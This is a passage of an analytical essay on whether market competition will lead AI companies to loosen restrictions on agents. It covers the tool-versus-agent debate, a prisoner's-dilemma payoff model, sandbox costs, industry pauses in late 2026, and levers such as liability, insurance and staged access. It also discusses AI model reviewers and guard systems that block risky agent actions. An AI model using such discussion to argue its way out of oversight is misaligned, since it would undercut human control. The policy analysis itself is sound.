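The last step matters most, because loosening a restriction can be reasonable. For example, Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a model reviewer, which caught far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's own experiment. The worry is that competition will lead companies to loosen restrictions before the evidence supports it, and none of the seven cases clearly shows this happening. Metros have kept their restrictions for decades, but a metro operator has no rival on its own track, so metros are weak evidence about companies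 with rivals.

### Tools, services and agents

The debate over whether restricted AI could compete began long before there were products to test the question. One early idea was *tool AI*, a system that only answers questions or makes predictions and leaves people to act on them. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would win. They would be worth more because they act without waiting for a person, and they would become more intelligent because they can learn from the results of their own actions.

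The economic case for letting agents work alone gets stronger as models get faster. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and an AI takes two seconds for each. If a person takes another 30 seconds to approve and carry out each step, the job takes 53 minutes. An agent working alone finishes in just over three minutes. With a model ten times as fast, the agent takes only 20 seconds, but the job still takes 50 minutes if a person handles each step.

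*Tools want to become agents* makes a more theoretical argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of all their resources, and the most powerful of these may be the AI itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act. If so, an owner who refuses is knowingly choosing a worse plan.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) was more hopeful about bounded systems. He argued that a growing collection of AI services could together do almost any task, including developing new services, without one general agent in charge. A translation service, for example, could become better than any human translator and still only translate. Drexler expected machines to have an advantage in tactical decisions that must be made quickly. He saw little competitive reason to hand over strategic decisions, because a planning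 service can offer options for people to choose from.

Drexler warns in his report that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later disclaimer in which he described the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a deliberately non-agentic system, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could use the system for research or to guard an AI agent. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by the agent would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

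Products on sale in 2026 support parts of all three positions. Branwen was right about the market, since AI companies now sell agents for coding, browsing and office work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that agents make business sense and users want them. But Branwen's economic argument works mainly against making a person approve every step, and much less against a boundary that lets an agent work freely inside it. Codex, for example, does most of its work in a sandbox without any review.

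The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge, fixed body of text, then use reinforcement learning to make it a better agent. Much of the model's ability plausibly comes from the first stage, which involves no action in the world.

Drexler's report fits the way companies package today's AI better than it fits the underlying models. Claude Code, Claude for Chrome and Claude Cowork are separate services with different boundaries, but each runs on a general model that could also do the others' work. The environment around the model limits each service, and a company can widen those limits by changing its software. A program that could only translate would be much harder to turn into something else.

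Bengio's guard roughly resembles the model reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Those reviewers are ordinary language models, so their record is evidence about how well one AI can check another, not about Scientist AI. None of the leading companies has replaced its agents with a non-agentic system.

### A game between two firms

Competing firms can end up loosening restrictions that all of them would rather keep. Suppose two firms each decide whether to restrict their AI system or open it up. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with firm A's first.

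| | B restricts | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A opens** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B restricts, A earns 13 by opening and 10 by restricting. If B opens, A earns 8 by opening and 6 by restricting. A earns more by opening in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both open and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had restricted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

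Now suppose a firm that opens its system expects to pay 4 in liability. Opening alone then earns 9 instead of 13, less than the 10 from restricting. Opening when the other firm is open earns 4, less than the 6 from restricting. Both firms therefore restrict. Any liability above 3 would have this effect. If the liability were between 2 and 3, each firm would want to do the opposite of the other, so one would open and the other would restrict.

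The cost has to apply to both firms. If only A faces it, B opens regardless of what A does. A then restricts, because restricting earns it 6 and opening earns it 4, and B earns 13. A country could cause this outcome by regulating its own AI companies while letting foreign ones sell to the same customers on easier terms.

Better agents could remove the dilemma without any penalty. Suppose improvements to the AI itself prevent so many accidents that each firm earns 12 when both are open. Both firms still open, but their combined profit is now 24, compared with 20 if both had restricted. If opening does more than 4 units of harm to other people, however, the overall result is still worse than if both had restricted.

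Real companies make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each company restricts its systems until the other opens, then opens permanently. A company that opens first gains 3 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. It does better to keep restricting if it values the next round's profit at least 60 per cent as much as this round's. If the other company takes two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to about 77 per cent. Restraint is therefore easier when companies can check on each other and expect to compete for a long time. A company that thinks the next model will decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

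### Is a sandbox like a highway?

The history of automated highways may make restricted deployment look harder than it is. A state had to pay for every mile of lane, but a company that has written a sandbox can copy it to a million computers for almost nothing, so the cost of preparing one more place in the break-even formula is close to zero. The company can also act alone. It can log what an agent does and can often undo it, unlike a car crash.

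Copying a sandbox is cheap, but somebody has to connect it to each customer's software and databases, keep its rules up to date, and do by hand whatever the agent can't. If 10,000 developers each spend five minutes a day on approvals and rules, that takes 833 hours a day, or about $83,000 a day at $100 an hour. Even a restriction that blocks only one task in ten may drive away a customer who mainly wanted that task. Logs help only if someone or something checks them, and even then some mistakes can't be undone.

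Low costs also make restrictions easy to abandon. A city can't recover the money it spent digging a metro tunnel, so it has good reason to keep running trains there. A software company can remove a sandbox from its product in a single update, and users can often turn it off themselves. Highways are therefore a poor guide to whether companies will adopt restrictions, but restrictions that are easy to adopt may not last.

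### Restraint in late 2026

AI companies have sometimes accepted delays and restrictions that the simple version of the game wouldn't predict. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, weren't good enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

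Anthropic separately delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

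Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that restraint is good for business, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed company. Investors may also have read the delay as a sign of how powerful the models had become.

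Amodei explains restraint by what he calls a race to the top. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this would make opening alone less profitable, because a firm that did so would lose staff. Amodei admits that the race to the bottom is also "very real", that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

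Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run probably did little to slow AI progress, because the company's other research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a projection by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, a benefit the projection doesn't measure.

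A pause on public release also doesn't limit how companies use their models internally. They can use their strongest models to help build the next ones, so competition can loosen restrictions where no customer would see it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

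Amodei's proposed legislation addresses this with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland's group projects that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

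Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked instead at when superintelligence would arrive. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but during each wait researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent support for the project's estimates.

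The rest of Amodei's plan would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. In the game, these rules would make opening less attractive for every American firm at once and help each firm find out what the others were doing.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while companies that make many small custom models can't. He has a point about fixed costs. A $5 million audit bill would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion a year, and half of revenue for one that earned $10 million.

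The strength of this objection to the plan depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei wrote about frontier models, so Congress could answer most of it by exempting small developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of safeguards, which the law would not cover if it exempted small developers. Sacks had told CBS News in September that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

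Companies have also made joint promises. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

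Binding rules have been slower to arrive. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington", and VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws or real enforcement in early December. Based on the game, we would expect firms that would rather restrict together than open together to ask for regulation. We would also expect this of large firms that wanted to burden small ones, so the companies' requests alone don't settle the argument with Sacks.

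These events show that competition doesn't prevent all restraint. They are weaker evidence about whether restraint will last, since Anthropic made its decisions while it was among the leaders and could reverse them without asking anyone.

### What could keep restrictions in place

Liability is the most direct way to change the payoffs. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving negligence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Foreign companies that sell in the EU fall under the same rules, which reduces the disadvantage to domestic firms.

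The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their private property and data. If an agent deleted a business's working database, the business would have to rely on its contract or on other law. Victims also have to show that the product caused the harm, although courts can make this easier in technically complex cases. If only one victim in ten wins compensation, the average award has to be 40 units to create the expected cost of 4 in the game. Victims cannot collect more than a company is able to pay, so liability is a weak deterrent against the worst accidents.

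Insurance could turn the risk of a rare, large loss into a regular bill that managers notice. If a sandbox cuts a customer's annual chance of a $2 million loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected annual loss falls from $40,000 to $10,000. An insurer could then offer a discount of up to $30,000 a year for keeping the sandbox on, which might pay for somebody to maintain it.

The Canadian company Armilla began selling insurance of roughly this kind in 2025, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. However, insurers normally set prices from years of claims, and an AI company may replace its model several times before a year of claims has accumulated. Insurers can also decline the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.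 An exclusion still puts some pressure on customers, who have to bear the loss, but it gives them no discount for using a sandbox.

Large buyers can require restrictions as a condition of sale. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using any system that didn't meet the requirements. This gave suppliers that wanted government business a reason to offer a version agencies could test and monitor. But agency officials could waive the requirements, and the memo didn't govern sales to anyone else, so a company could sell a restricted version to the government and an open one to the public. Large buyers may also demand fewer restrictions if they care more about getting the work done.

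Common standards would let companies adopt restrictions together, if they can agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

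Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other limits, partly because developers could game this one. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. Perplexity is also much further removed from any particular harm than the tests in the safety standard for warehouse trucks, which use cylinders to stand in for the bodies and legs that a truck must not hit. A standard for sandboxes could be closer to the truck test, since an engineer can check directly whether a program reaches a forbidden file.

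The remaining measure is to widen access in stages, as robotaxi companies do with their service areas. Anthropic's limit on internal use of a frontier model is an example from AI. This approach works better under competition than a fixed restriction because a company can offer customers more access as it collects evidence. It also gives the company a reason to collect that evidence.

Early stages reveal common failures much sooner than rare ones. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one action in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 independent actions without such harm. If a thousand users each had the agent take 30 actions a day, the company would have enough in one day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take the same users about 1,000 days. These users would have to be doing the same kinds of work as later users, and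 the company would have to restart the count if a new model behaved differently.
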